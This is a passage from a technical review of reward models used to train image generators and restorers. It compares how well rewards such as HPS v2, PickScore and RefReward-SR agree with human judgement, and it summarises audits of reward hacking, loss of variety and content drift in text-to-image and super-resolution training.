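Yao and colleagues' ablation gives better evidence because it added the parts of the reward one at a time. Training on preferences alone increased the ArcFace angle between restored and true faces from 54.1° to 74.0°, so the pictures became more attractive but much less like the right person. Adding only the identity reward reduced the angle to 47.1°. LPIPS and the error in landmark positions also improved over the starting point, although neither was yet part of the reward. Exploiting ArcFace's quirks wouldn't be expected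 to place eyes and mouths more accurately, so the restorer probably did learn to preserve the face better.

More accurate information about the person had a similar effect without any reward training. In a separate experiment, the angle was 61.0° with no caption, 58.6° with a caption written from the damaged photograph, and 54.4° with one written from the true photograph. A deliberately contradictory caption increased it to 64.5°. A user might have the kind of information in the true caption, such as the colour of the person's eyes, but the identity reward is available only in training.

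People preferred the anchored results in both studies that asked them. DSPO's human-trained version won 73.6% and 75.6% of comparisons with the original restorer on two sets of real photographs. In Fan and colleagues' study, 20 volunteers preferred Bird-SR to the original DiT4SR in 95.2% of comparisons for realism and 75.2% for fidelity. The realism figure is surprisingly high, given that the automatic quality scores had barely changed. In both studies, people judged the restorations against the low-quality input, so they would accept a crisp "80" that fits the thumbnail even if the number was wrong.

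The outputs of Pref-Restore's final version also lost some realism as a set. Their FID against the true test images worsened from 13.9 to 23.7, even as identity, LPIPS and landmark positions improved. The perception-distortion tradeoff could explain this, and so could a loss of variety. When Yao and colleagues restored each face 16 times from different random noise, the standard deviation of the ArcFace angle fell from 3.25° before reward training to 1.72° after it. They describe this as lower restoration uncertainty, but the damaged photograph contains no more information than before. The restorer's outputs vary less, so comparing them reveals less about which features are uncertain.

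## Tests of reward models against human judgement

Searching for high-reward images, or training a generator to make them, can correct content only if the reward model gives lower scores to images with the wrong content. Researchers can check this before they optimise anything by asking people to choose one image from each of many pairs and counting how often the reward model scores the chosen image higher. The results depend heavily on the kind of pairs they use.

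### How the standard reward models learned from people

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, used real users' prompts, each with four to nine generated images. Annotators from a labelling company rated every image for agreement with the prompt, image quality (which the researchers called "fidelity") and harmlessness, and then ranked the images for each prompt. The rankings for 8,878 prompts gave 136,892 pairs, which the researchers used to fine-tune BLIP, a network trained on captioned images, into the ImageReward model. They also ranked six image generators themselves. ImageReward's average scores gave the same order, while CLIP's had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the researchers' ranking. Ranking generators by their average score over many images is much easier than choosing between two images, though.

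For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected choices from web app users who wanted the pictures for themselves. The users typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The reward model PickScore is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on 583,747 of these comparisons. On held-out choices it scored 70.5%, against 61.1% for ImageReward and 56.8% for random guessing. A prediction earned half a point if either it or the user's choice was a tie, but not both. Human experts, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers, scored 68.0%. The researchers point out that the experts didn't know what the user had in mind. They also noticed that PickScore sometimes scored the prettier image higher than the one that matched the prompt.

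For *Human Preference Score v2* (HPS v2), Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 57 contractors, who weighed agreement with the prompt against visual appeal. Their dataset has 798,090 choices among 433,760 images. Most of the choices come from 107,515 groups of four images, each ranked by one person, so choices within a group are not independent. Ten people ranked each group in the test set. They agreed on 93.1% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the much weaker GLIDE, but on only 65.2% of those between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. Reward-guided search usually compares several images from one generator, and these are probably at least as hard to tell apart.

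*HPSv3* (2025) describes a stricter procedure, in which 9 to 19 annotators judged most pairs and a filter kept only pairs with more than 95% confidence in the annotators' agreement. This left 1.17 million comparisons for training. The labels should be cleaner, but the filter also removes pairs on which annotators were more divided.

Developers still use the 2023 reward models and data in 2026. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) lists HPS v2, PickScore and ImageReward among current training rewards, along with object detectors and multimodal language models such as UnifiedReward. *Personalize at Test Time* (October 2026) fitted separate rewards to 631 of Pick-a-Pic's users.

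### Clean images against malformed ones

Hong and colleagues also tested whether reward models can detect obvious structural errors. They assembled 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair were made for the same prompt, and people had judged one clean and the other visibly malformed. A reward model received 1 point for scoring the clean image higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for scoring the malformed image higher.

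| Reward | What it scores | Clean higher | Tie | Malformed higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | image quality | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic Score | beauty | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | image quality | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS v2 | human preference | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | match with the prompt | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | whether the named objects are present | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
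| UnifiedReward | quality and match with the prompt | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | human preference | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | absence of artefacts | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, a coin flip would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so HPS v2 and DeQA did no better than chance. MANIQA and Aesthetic Score did significantly worse than chance, which means that a search guided by either would tend to pick the malformed image. (MANIQA is one of the three networks that Li and colleagues used to choose among restorations.)

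The rule for ties makes some rewards look more alike than they are. Grounding DINO, an object detector, scores about as well as a weak preference model, but it tied on 143 pairs and was right on 46 of the other 59. UnifiedReward was right on 78% of the pairs it didn't tie, close to ArtifactReward's 80%, although those pairs may have been easier. In a search, a tie leaves the decision to chance or to a second reward, which does less harm than giving the malformed image a clearly higher score.

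The researchers built ArtifactReward by prompting Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a multimodal language model, to say whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". An automatic procedure rewrote the question to best separate about 200 labelled images. The paper describes no separate test split, so the 80% may have been measured partly on images used to tune the question. Even with a separate split, the same team would have chosen both the question and the examples of what counts as an artefact. A test on images from other generators, labelled by other people, would show how much of the lead is real.

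Hong and colleagues trained generators on several of the older rewards, and malformed objects persisted with each one. These errors are easy to detect because they are visible in the image alone.

### Images with more detail than the prompt

Reward models can also penalise detail that people like. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, attribute this to the way CLIP and BLIP learn to match images with captions. They approximate the CLIP score of an image $v$ and a text $t$ as

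$$\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t)+I(v|t)\big)}}$$

where $I(t)$ is the information in the text, $I(v;t)$ is the information that image and text share, and $I(v|t)$ is everything else in the image. Suppose that the prompt carries 10 bits. A plain image that shares 8 of them and adds 8 bits of its own scores 0.63. A richer image that shares 9 and adds 27 scores 0.47, even though it matches the prompt better. The formula is a heuristic, since CLIP actually computes the angle between two vectors.

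One test used a language model to expand 360,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic. A detailed image was generated from each expanded prompt and placed next to the pair of images that a Pick-a-Pic user had originally compared.

| Reward | User's choice above the rejected image | Detailed image above the user's choice |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% |
| ImageReward | 64.6% | 58.0% |
| HPS v2 | 67.0% | 71.6% |
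| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| ICT-HP (the paper's reward) | 66.4% | 100% |

The last column overstates the evidence. The dataset automatically ranks the detailed images first because they came from a better prompt. ICT-HP was trained on images of the same kind and evidently learned to recognise them. It was less accurate than PickScore at predicting users' actual choices.

The paper's user study is more convincing. Ten people compared images for 300 prompts, and a generator trained on ICT-HP had a win rate of 71.4% against the same generator trained on PickScore, so people seem to like the extra detail.

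This kind of reward is unsuitable for image restoration without changes. Half of ICT-HP measures whether the image contains what the text describes, and it is designed not to penalise anything the image adds. The other half scores the image alone. That suits someone who wants a rich illustration, but if a restorer added a bicycle beside a road sign, neither half would penalise the bicycle for being invented.

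### Reward models for filling holes

Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Follow-Your-Preference*, tested nine reward models on inpainting guided by a prompt that describes the picture. A generator made 16 candidates for each masked image, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained the generator on those pairs. The researchers did this with two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, and scored the results with all nine reward models and GPT-4.

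They judged three of the nine reward models unreliable as evaluators: CLIPScore, the Perception Encoder (another network trained on images and text), and VQAScore, which uses a multimodal model's answer to whether the picture shows what the prompt describes. FLUX.1 Fill sometimes scored lower on one of these models after training on pairs that model had picked. But the differences were tiny. CLIPScore, for example, fell from 26.244 to 26.233 on one benchmark, which could easily be noise from training.

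The best reward depended on the generator. GPT-4's average mark for BrushNet on the main benchmark rose from 79.4 to 82.7 out of 100 with PickScore, but only to 79.9 with HPS v2. For FLUX.1 Fill, HPS v2 gave the largest gain, from 83.9 to 84.7. Shen and colleagues attribute this to HPS v2 giving higher scores to bright, busy, vivid pictures, and PickScore to dimmer, simpler, more muted ones. BrushNet's pictures are already vivid, so HPS v2 makes them too vivid.

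Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Follow-Your-Preference++*, looked for the source of these preferences in the training data. They had GPT-4 rate the colours in 1,000 image pairs from each dataset. The preferred images scored 4.1 points higher than the rejected ones in HPS v2's data and 0.2 points lower in Pick-a-Pic. The difference in HPS v2's data probably explains why that model scores vivid colours higher. Pick-a-Pic is too close to neutral to explain a preference for muted colours in PickScore, which may only seem to have one when compared with HPS v2.

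Both papers recommend averaging each candidate's rank across all nine models. Averaging can cancel opposite biases but not ones the models share, and Yuan and colleagues found that it still led to some reward hacking. It also improved content very little. Training BrushNet on the average raised its score from GPT-4 by 3.7 points, of which 3.2 were for aesthetics, 0.4 for agreement with the prompt and context, and almost none for structure.

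In the same study, volunteers compared 500 pairs of inpainted images. GPT-4 agreed with them on 86% of pairs, HPS v2 on 82%, PickScore and Aesthetic Score on 80%, and ImageReward on 77%. ImageReward, the worst of the five on this test, was the best of the established rewards on the clean and malformed pairs, where it scored 68%, compared with 53% for HPS v2 and 42% for Aesthetic Score. A single figure for agreement with people therefore means little without a description of the pairs. If one image in each pair is more attractive overall, a reward can agree with people most of the time and still fail to penalise a malformed hand.

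### Judging plausibility and judging truth

Preference data for text-to-image models includes no real scene to compare the images with. Kirstain and colleagues argue that image generation is mainly used for fiction, which no camera could capture, so it is sensible to judge images by what the user wants. A restored photograph is different because it can misrepresent something that happened.

A rater who sees only the output can catch some drift by judging whether it looks like a real photograph, but can't tell whether it shows the right scene. Yuan and colleagues also trained the two generators to remove objects, using an empty prompt. The LPIPS distance between the results and real photographs of the background fell from 0.082 to 0.071 for BrushNet and from 0.051 to 0.047 for FLUX.1 Fill. They attribute this to fewer invented objects, although they didn't count them. In this task, a plausible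 result also tends to be accurate, because the most plausible thing behind a removed object is usually more of the same background.

Reward model scores and human judgements differ when several answers are plausible. In an experiment by Jin and colleagues, people had no clear preference between two restorations of blurred faces until they saw the true face.

Raters' preferences can even duplicate a prior the generator has already learned. Suppose raters compare a crisp "80" with a crisp "30" and choose "80" 60% of the time because such signs are more common. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward for "80" is then higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$. At $\beta=1$, this difference would raise a generator's probability of drawing "80" from 0.60 to 0.69, even though the raters supplied no new evidence about any particular sign.

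### An evaluator that sees the low-resolution input

Song, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *RefReward-SR*, showed both the annotators and the reward model the low-resolution input. They degraded 5,130 photographs and enlarged them with eight super-resolution systems. Each annotator ranked four candidates, sometimes including the original photograph, by how well they agreed with the input and how natural they looked. The instructions gave examples of disagreement, such as a blurry tiger restored as a cat or a wooden fence restored as metal railings. When one candidate was more faithful and another more natural, annotators decided for themselves how to weigh the two. At least three people ranked each group of candidates, and 4,699 groups remained after quality control.

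The reward model is Qwen3-VL 8B, a multimodal language model, trained with GRPO to reproduce the rankings. It writes an explanation and then a score. It scores each candidate several times, and the size of the gap between two candidates, relative to the spread of their scores, gives a probability $\hat p$ that one beats the other. With $p$ equal to 1, 0.5 or 0 for a win, tie or loss according to the annotators, its reward for each comparison is

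$$\sqrt{p\,\hat p}+\sqrt{(1-p)(1-\hat p)}$$

If people preferred a candidate and the model gave it a probability of 0.81, for example, the reward is 0.9.

The table shows how often each evaluator agreed with human annotators about pairs of candidates. The two new systems did not contribute to the training data.

| Evaluator | What it compares the output with | Familiar systems | Including new systems |
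|---|---|---|---|
| Other annotators | input | 84.7% | 81.8% |
| RefReward-SR | input | 85.0% | 80.2% |
| LPIPS | true image | 62.5% | 58.8% |
| MUSIQ | nothing | 60.9% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | input | 58.8% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | input | 52.5% | 49.7% |
| PSNR | true image | 41.8% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, untrained | input | 31.8% | 26.1% |

RefReward-SR agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. Access to the input can't be the whole reason, because the general-purpose language models used the same prompt design and did much worse. Training on this kind of ranking clearly matters. The paper doesn't isolate what the input adds, because it doesn't test the same network trained on the same rankings without the input.

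Ties also lower the language models' figures, because these models often give several candidates the same score and the measure counts a tie as a disagreement unless the annotators tied too. On a more lenient measure, which accepts a tie for first place, the untrained Qwen model gave the annotators' favourite the top score in 67.5% of the familiar groups.

Song and colleagues then used RefReward-SR, together with LPIPS and DeQA, to train C-FLUX, a super-resolution model. On real photographs, PSNR rose from 24.42 to 24.68, LPIPS improved from 0.338 to 0.320 and MUSIQ rose from 68.7 to 71.7. Fifteen volunteers, who also saw the input, compared five systems on 20 pictures. The new model won 72.7% of its comparisons, against 67.1% for a version of C-FLUX trained with DPO and 60.2% for the original.

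It is harder to say how much of this came from RefReward-SR. Without it, five of the six quality metrics were higher and the fidelity metrics fell only slightly. The paper's evidence that RefReward-SR prevented semantic errors is a set of example images in which structures become twisted without it. LPIPS, which needs the true image, was mainly responsible for keeping the output close to the original.

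### What the input can and cannot settle

Showing the evaluator the input helps because many errors contradict it. An evaluator would have no reason to mark down a sharp cat without seeing that the input was a blurry tiger. The same applies to a house restored as a pile of snow, or to a window added to a blank wall. Real restorers make many such mistakes, and a reward that detects them needs neither the true image nor a caption, so developers can use it on ordinary photographs.

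RefReward-SR may still miss small errors. It scores the whole picture and up to four crops, then averages the scores in proportion to area. Each crop has to cover at least 10% of the picture, so a distant road sign would never get its own crop, though allowing smaller crops could fix that.

No crop of an ambiguous thumbnail can show whether it contains a "30" or an "80", and annotators who see the input face the same limit. They preferred the output of one super-resolution system, LucidFlux, to the true photograph in 14.2% of comparisons, and that of another, HYPIR, in 12.8%. In some of these cases, the output may have had the same content as the photograph and only been sharper. A reward model trained on these rankings still learns to score the true image lower in such cases.

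The published agreement figures can't show how often this leads to wrong content. Quality control removed groups on which annotators disagreed substantially, and these probably included ambiguous inputs. For the remaining groups, the standard of correctness is the opinion of people who didn't know which scene was real.

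## What changes in the images when a reward is pushed hard

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of image pairs is weak evidence about what happens when a generator is trained on that reward, because training produces images unlike those in the test. Several groups have therefore run audits, in which they train a generator on one reward and track other measures not used in training. In these audits, reward hacking is visible when the reward keeps rising while the other measures fall.

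### Training on one reward and tracking the rest

Hong and colleagues audited Janus-Pro, an autoregressive generator with 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions. They trained it for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards: HPS v2, the object detector Grounding DINO, the prompt-matching model ORM, and HPS v2 combined with Grounding DINO.

Each reward mainly improved the measures closely related to it. Training on HPS v2 raised aesthetic scores but lowered scores for correct objects and prompt agreement, and the run's metrics began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised the object and prompt scores but lowered the aesthetic ones. PickScore and UnifiedReward, which no run used for training, did not rise consistently under any reward. Combining HPS v2 with Grounding DINO gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the images were still oversaturated.

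Pushing HPS v2 hard led to vivid colours and busy backgrounds, while pushing Grounding DINO or ORM led to simple scenes with one prominent object. Malformed content appeared under all four rewards, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. This fits the same paper's paired test, in which HPS v2 was no better than chance at scoring clean images above malformed ones.

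The same paper also contains evidence that training on these rewards can help. On WISE, a benchmark that tests knowledge of the world, GPT-4o scored the images for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics. (One prompt asks for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, so the picture should show mooncakes.)

| Training reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B |
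|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.434 | 0.547 |
| HPS v2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.416 | 0.475 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.445 | 0.517 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.442 | 0.580 |
| HPS v2 and Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.478 | 0.570 |

Every reward improved the small model's consistency and realism, even HPS v2, which is not designed to test knowledge. HPS v2 lowered both in the large model, though the fall in consistency is small enough to be noise. The fall in realism is larger. This is probably because the small model's images were poor enough for almost any sensible reward to improve them, while the large model had less to gain, so the reward's biases mattered more. If so, results from weak generators will make reward training look safer than it is for strong ones.

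### Legible text at the expense of the picture

Objective rewards can also cause this kind of damage. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw legible text, with character-recognition software as the reward. Text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.93 in 600 steps, but the images became noisy, with blurred backgrounds. Accuracy on GenEval, a test of whether an image contains the right objects in the right number and arrangement, fell from 0.63 to 0.52.

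Some of the noise may come from the training method. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes a sampler called CPS, whose developers blame reward hacking on the excessive randomness that GRPO's usual samplers add.

GRPO can also exaggerate tiny differences in reward, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If half of a group scores 0.280 and the other half 0.281, the advantages are the same as if the scores had been 0 and 1. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) reports that CLIP and HPS v2.1 give very similar scores to images made from the same prompt, so training mostly optimizes for meaningless differences.

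This can't be the whole explanation. When He and colleagues left out the division, the average HPSv3 score of the text-trained generator rose only from 8.11 to 8.32, still well below the 9.70 it had before training. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) found that visual quality fell during training on single-score rewards, including HPSv3, whose scores were widely spread.

The usual remedy is a KL penalty, but He and colleagues argue that it slows training on images whose rewards are trustworthy. Their *gated* penalty applies only to images that score suspiciously well. For each image, they compute

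$$U(x)=w\big(r(x)\big)-\frac{1}{2}\Big[w\big(r_1(x)\big)+w\big(r_2(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $r$ is the training reward, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are Aesthetic Score and ImageReward, and $w$ is the fraction of the batch that the image beats on each. If an image beats 90% of the batch on legible text but only 20% on Aesthetic Score and 30% on ImageReward, $U$ is 0.65. The penalty goes to the roughly 10% of images with the highest $U$.

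The method also periodically replaces the reference copy with the current generator, so the penalty no longer limits how far the generator can move from the original in total. Finally, it multiplies each positive advantage by the distance between that image and its nearest neighbour in the group, measured in DINOv3 features, so good images count for more when they are unusual.

The table shows two experiments, one with text accuracy as the reward and one with GenEval. Variety is the average distance between images made from the same prompt.

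| Method | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Variety | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO reached almost the same reward as unpenalised training and avoided most of the damage. The evidence is weaker than the paper suggests, because two of its five "unseen" quality metrics, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward, also control the gate. The other three, HPSv3, PickScore and CLIPScore, are fairer tests. All were at or above their starting values after 600 steps of text training, but HPSv3 and PickScore ended slightly below them after GenEval training. When He and colleagues extended the text training to 1,400 steps, accuracy reached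 0.96, but GenEval, HPSv3 and variety all fell below the original model's values. The gate also depends on what its two models can detect, and Aesthetic Score did worse than chance on Hong and colleagues' malformed images.

An ordinary KL penalty can also prevent useful changes in content. He et al. trained generators to draw one to nine objects, then asked them for ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time, GRPO without a penalty 28%, and GARDO 38%. With the KL penalty applied to every image, the success rate was only 9% at $\beta=0.04$, though it was 27% at $\beta=0.01$.

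### When quality peaks before the reward does

Much larger reward models have the same problem. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built one from about 5 million votes on Arena, a website where people compare the outputs of competing models. They trained FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter generator, on either this reward or PickScore. Both rewards kept rising after image quality had levelled off and begun to fall.

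Gemini 3.5 Flash judged each trained generator against the original, and each result is for the best of five checkpoints. The generator trained on the Arena reward alone won 50.7% of comparisons, and the one trained only on a checklist of what the prompt asks for won 36.6%. Training on both rewards raised the win rate to 58.9%. Adding a penalty for unrequested additions, applied only when the prompt called for strict adherence, raised it to 64.2%.

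Rewarding both preference and agreement with the prompt did not eliminate semantic drift. Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of their best generator and found two recurring forms of drift: garbled text that nobody had requested, and photographic realism in place of a requested illustration style.

The researchers wrote detectors for the two faults and tried two ways of using them. Adding the detectors' scores to the reward lowered the win rate from 64.2% to 52.6%, perhaps because the generator was then trained to pass the detectors as well as to make preferred images. The second method used the detectors as a veto, which cancels any positive preference score for an image with a detected fault but adds nothing to the score of an image without one. The win rate with the veto was 63.5%, still no better than without detectors. Averaging the weights of the veto generator and the one trained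 without detectors gave 66.0%. In live votes on Arena, the averaged generator was rated 69 points above the original, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The reward's training data also came from Arena, so the votes are good evidence that Arena's users like the images but weaker evidence that other people do.

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo with CLIP as the only reward and tracked HP, a model of human preference. After 200 steps, CLIP had risen by 3.4% and HP had fallen by 0.05%. After 400 steps, CLIP had risen by 7.3% and HP had fallen by 4.4%. Stopping early, at 200 steps, would have kept nearly half the CLIP gain with almost no drop in HP.

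One objection to early stopping is that it leaves the supposed cause of reward hacking in place, which is the use of a single target for all prompts even though some prompts allow much higher scores than others. The argument is not convincing as stated, because its example of a loss with a single target is a constant minus the reward, and the constant has no effect on the gradient. The proposed remedy could work for another reason. It generates 50 images per prompt in advance and uses the best combinations of scores among them as targets, so the pressure to raise the reward fades as an image approaches scores that the original generator could already reach.

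The paper also shows that average scores can hide losses in individual images. After training on HPS v2 alone, 88.3% of images scored higher than the original model's on that reward, but only 8.0% scored higher on all four rewards. If each score were an independent coin flip, that share would be 6.25%. It was 12.7% with an equal mixture of the four rewards and 17.1% with the method that sets separate targets for each prompt. Ten annotators preferred that method's images to the original model's in 76% of comparisons, so people can prefer an image even when some of its scores have fallen.

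### Loss of variety

A generator can lose variety without any single image looking wrong. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) trained two versions of Stable Diffusion by backpropagating gradients from PickScore or HPS v2. After training on PickScore, the larger version, SDXL, drew nearly the same pose and background each time the prompt was an astronaut on a rainbow unicorn.

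They also found KL penalties hard to set. A strength that suited SDXL made training break down in the smaller model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and each setting took 32 GPU-hours to try. Their alternative needs no further training. It begins denoising with the original generator, which settles the overall composition, and gradually shifts to the reward-trained one for the details. For a given reward, this kept more variety than KL penalties did. In a study with 36 participants, people also preferred it to the reward-trained generator alone for variety and quality. Running it requires both sets of weights.

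*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DRIFT, a training method meant to preserve variety (the acronym is unrelated to semantic drift). DRIFT generates twice as many candidates as it needs and trains on a half whose scores are close together, which leaves out extreme scores. It also adds noise to the prompt's embedding and gives a capped bonus to images that differ from the rest of their group.

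The table shows four measures of variety for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore, with the trained generators compared at equal reward. The DreamSim and CLIP scores measure how much images differ in each network's features. Recall is the share of the original generator's outputs that the trained one still covers, and the Vendi score is roughly the number of distinct images in a set.

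| Method | DreamSim | CLIP | Recall | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.647 | 0.213 | 1.000 | 72.7 |
| GRPO | 0.376 | 0.097 | 0.069 | 36.2 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.401 | 0.109 | 0.083 | 39.1 |
| GARDO | 0.444 | 0.118 | 0.139 | 43.1 |
| DRIFT | 0.469 | 0.124 | 0.172 | 44.0 |

DRIFT's largest reported gain is in recall, with an average relative improvement of 81% over the competing methods, but its recall is still only 17% of the original model's. With HPS v2 as the reward, its recall was no better than that of GRPO with a KL penalty. DreamSim also supplies the bonus in training, so the other three columns are more independent. However, Jena and colleagues point out that recall falls whenever the images move away from the original model's, even if they remain equally varied. The Vendi score doesn't have this problem, and it still fell by 39% with DRIFT and by half with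 plain GRPO.

Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *iADD*, attribute part of the loss to which denoising steps are trained. Their method starts by training only a few steps, including early ones, and adds more over time. It also resamples particles during training, dropping unpromising images and branching from promising ones. With CLIPScore as the reward, Stable Diffusion 1.4's average score rose from 0.327 to 0.355. Its Inception Score, which is high when a classifier confidently assigns images to many different classes, fell from 1.351 to 1.324. Forty raters preferred the results to those of DDPO, a standard policy-gradient method, and B²-DiffuRL, an extension of it.

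The measures of variety don't always agree, so it is easy to choose one that favours a particular method. On prompts about animals, Jena and colleagues' method had a higher Inception Score than a combination of iADD and GRPO (1.315 against 1.294) but a lower average LPIPS distance between images of the same prompt (0.753 against 0.778).

In the *iADD* paper, Neupane and colleagues tested DDPO, B²-DiffuRL and iADD on 3D indoor scenes, with a reward for placing a television stand so that it faced a bed. They compared the methods once each had reached the same average reward. The collision rate, which reflects overlapping furniture, was 53.9% for the original generator, 63.4% for DDPO, 64.1% for B²-DiffuRL and 59.2% for iADD. All three methods put the stand in the right place partly by pushing objects into each other, and iADD did so least.

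### What each remedy fixes and what it costs

| Remedy | What it fixed | What it cost or left unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on every image | Quality and variety stayed close to the original's | Less reward for the same training; a strong penalty blocked new skills such as drawing ten objects |
| Gated KL penalty | Nearly full reward with much less damage | Two extra reward models; quality and variety slipped in a longer run |
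| Several rewards together | Preference and agreement with the prompt rose together | Malformed objects, garbled text and changes of style |
| Artefact reward | Realism | Some aesthetic quality; little effect on consistency |
| Veto by fault detectors | Avoided the harm of adding the detectors' scores to the reward | Someone must find each fault first; no higher win rate by itself |
| Diversity terms | Variety, which stayed close to or above the original's in *GARDO*'s own tests | Extra computation; variety still far below the original's in the *Beyond the Dirac Delta* tests |
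| Early stopping | Most of the damage that comes late in training | Part of the reward; needs a measure that detects the damage |

The artefact reward in the table is Hong and colleagues' ArtifactReward. Adding it to HPS v2 raised the 7-billion-parameter model's realism on WISE from 0.475 to 0.661, above the original model's 0.547, but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.653 to 0.582. Consistency, which measures whether the pictures show the right thing, rose only from 0.416 to 0.426, still below the original model's 0.434.

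### A test for displaced drift

Drift is *displaced* when a reward removes errors from the property it measures and errors increase somewhere else. The audits suggest a test that a reader can apply to any claimed correction:

1. Fix a gain in reward, and compare each method at the point in training where it reaches that gain. Include the plain method, stopped early.
2. Compare metrics that the training never used, whether as a reward, in a gate or veto, or to choose a checkpoint.
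3. Have people compare the outputs with the true image and count errors of content.
4. Generate many outputs for each input and measure how much they vary.

The first step matters because a method that barely changes the generator will also do little damage. In He and colleagues' text experiment, GRPO with a penalty on every image scored higher than GARDO on HPSv3 but lower on text accuracy (0.86 versus 0.92). Without results for unpenalised GRPO stopped at a text accuracy of 0.86, it is hard to know whether the penalty did anything that early stopping wouldn't have done.

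If errors against the true image fall for a given gain in reward and the other measures hold steady, the reward has corrected drift. If the reward rises while any other measure gets worse, at least some of the drift has moved to another property of the images.

| Study | Equal reward | Unused metrics | People with the true image | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | no | yes | no | no |
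| *GARDO* | nearly | three | no | yes |
| Jena and colleagues | yes | agreement with the prompt | no | yes |
| *Beyond the Dirac Delta* | yes | distance from the original's images | no | yes |
| *iADD* | 3D scenes | collisions | no | yes |
| Ban and colleagues | no | second AI judge and live votes | no | no |
| *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport* | no | three preference models | no | no |

None of the studies meets every part of the test, though *GARDO* and the 3D experiment in *iADD* come closest. The third column is empty because these studies generate new images or scenes from a prompt or a layout goal, so there is no true image to compare against. We can therefore only infer how their results apply to inverse problems.

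Some direct evidence supports that inference. In *FinPercep-RM*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained super-resolution systems using the quality metrics CLIP-IQA and MANIQA as rewards. The rewards rose, but compared with the true photographs, the results had local artefacts and a "painterly" look. They attribute this to using one score for the whole picture, which hardly changes when a small region is distorted. Their reward model also predicts a map of defects. To train it, they pasted regions of restored images into 30,000 true ones and marked where the results differed from the originals. In use, the model receives only the restored image, so it can detect smeared brickwork but not a sharp "80" that should be a different number.

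Rewards for closeness to a target image can also be hacked. *Iterative Inference-time Scaling with Adaptive Frequency Steering for Image Super-Resolution* (2025) steers restorations towards a stand-in for the true image and reports clear reward hacking when LPIPS was the only reward.

A restorer also has to fit its measurement, which should prevent some of the changes found in the text-to-image audits. For example, it can't make a dim street vivid if the thumbnail shows how bright the street is. But a strong reward will probably affect details that the measurement doesn't determine, such as the number on a distant sign, much as it affects a picture made from a prompt.

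The fourth step of the test also needs a different standard in restoration, where samples should vary only as much as the measurement leaves the image uncertain. Suppose that the number in a thumbnail is "80" with probability 0.95 and "30" with probability 0.05. A perfect posterior sampler gets the number wrong 9.5% of the time. A bonus for differing from the other samples makes "30" appear more often, and if it were strong enough to make the two numbers equally common, the restorer would be wrong half the time.
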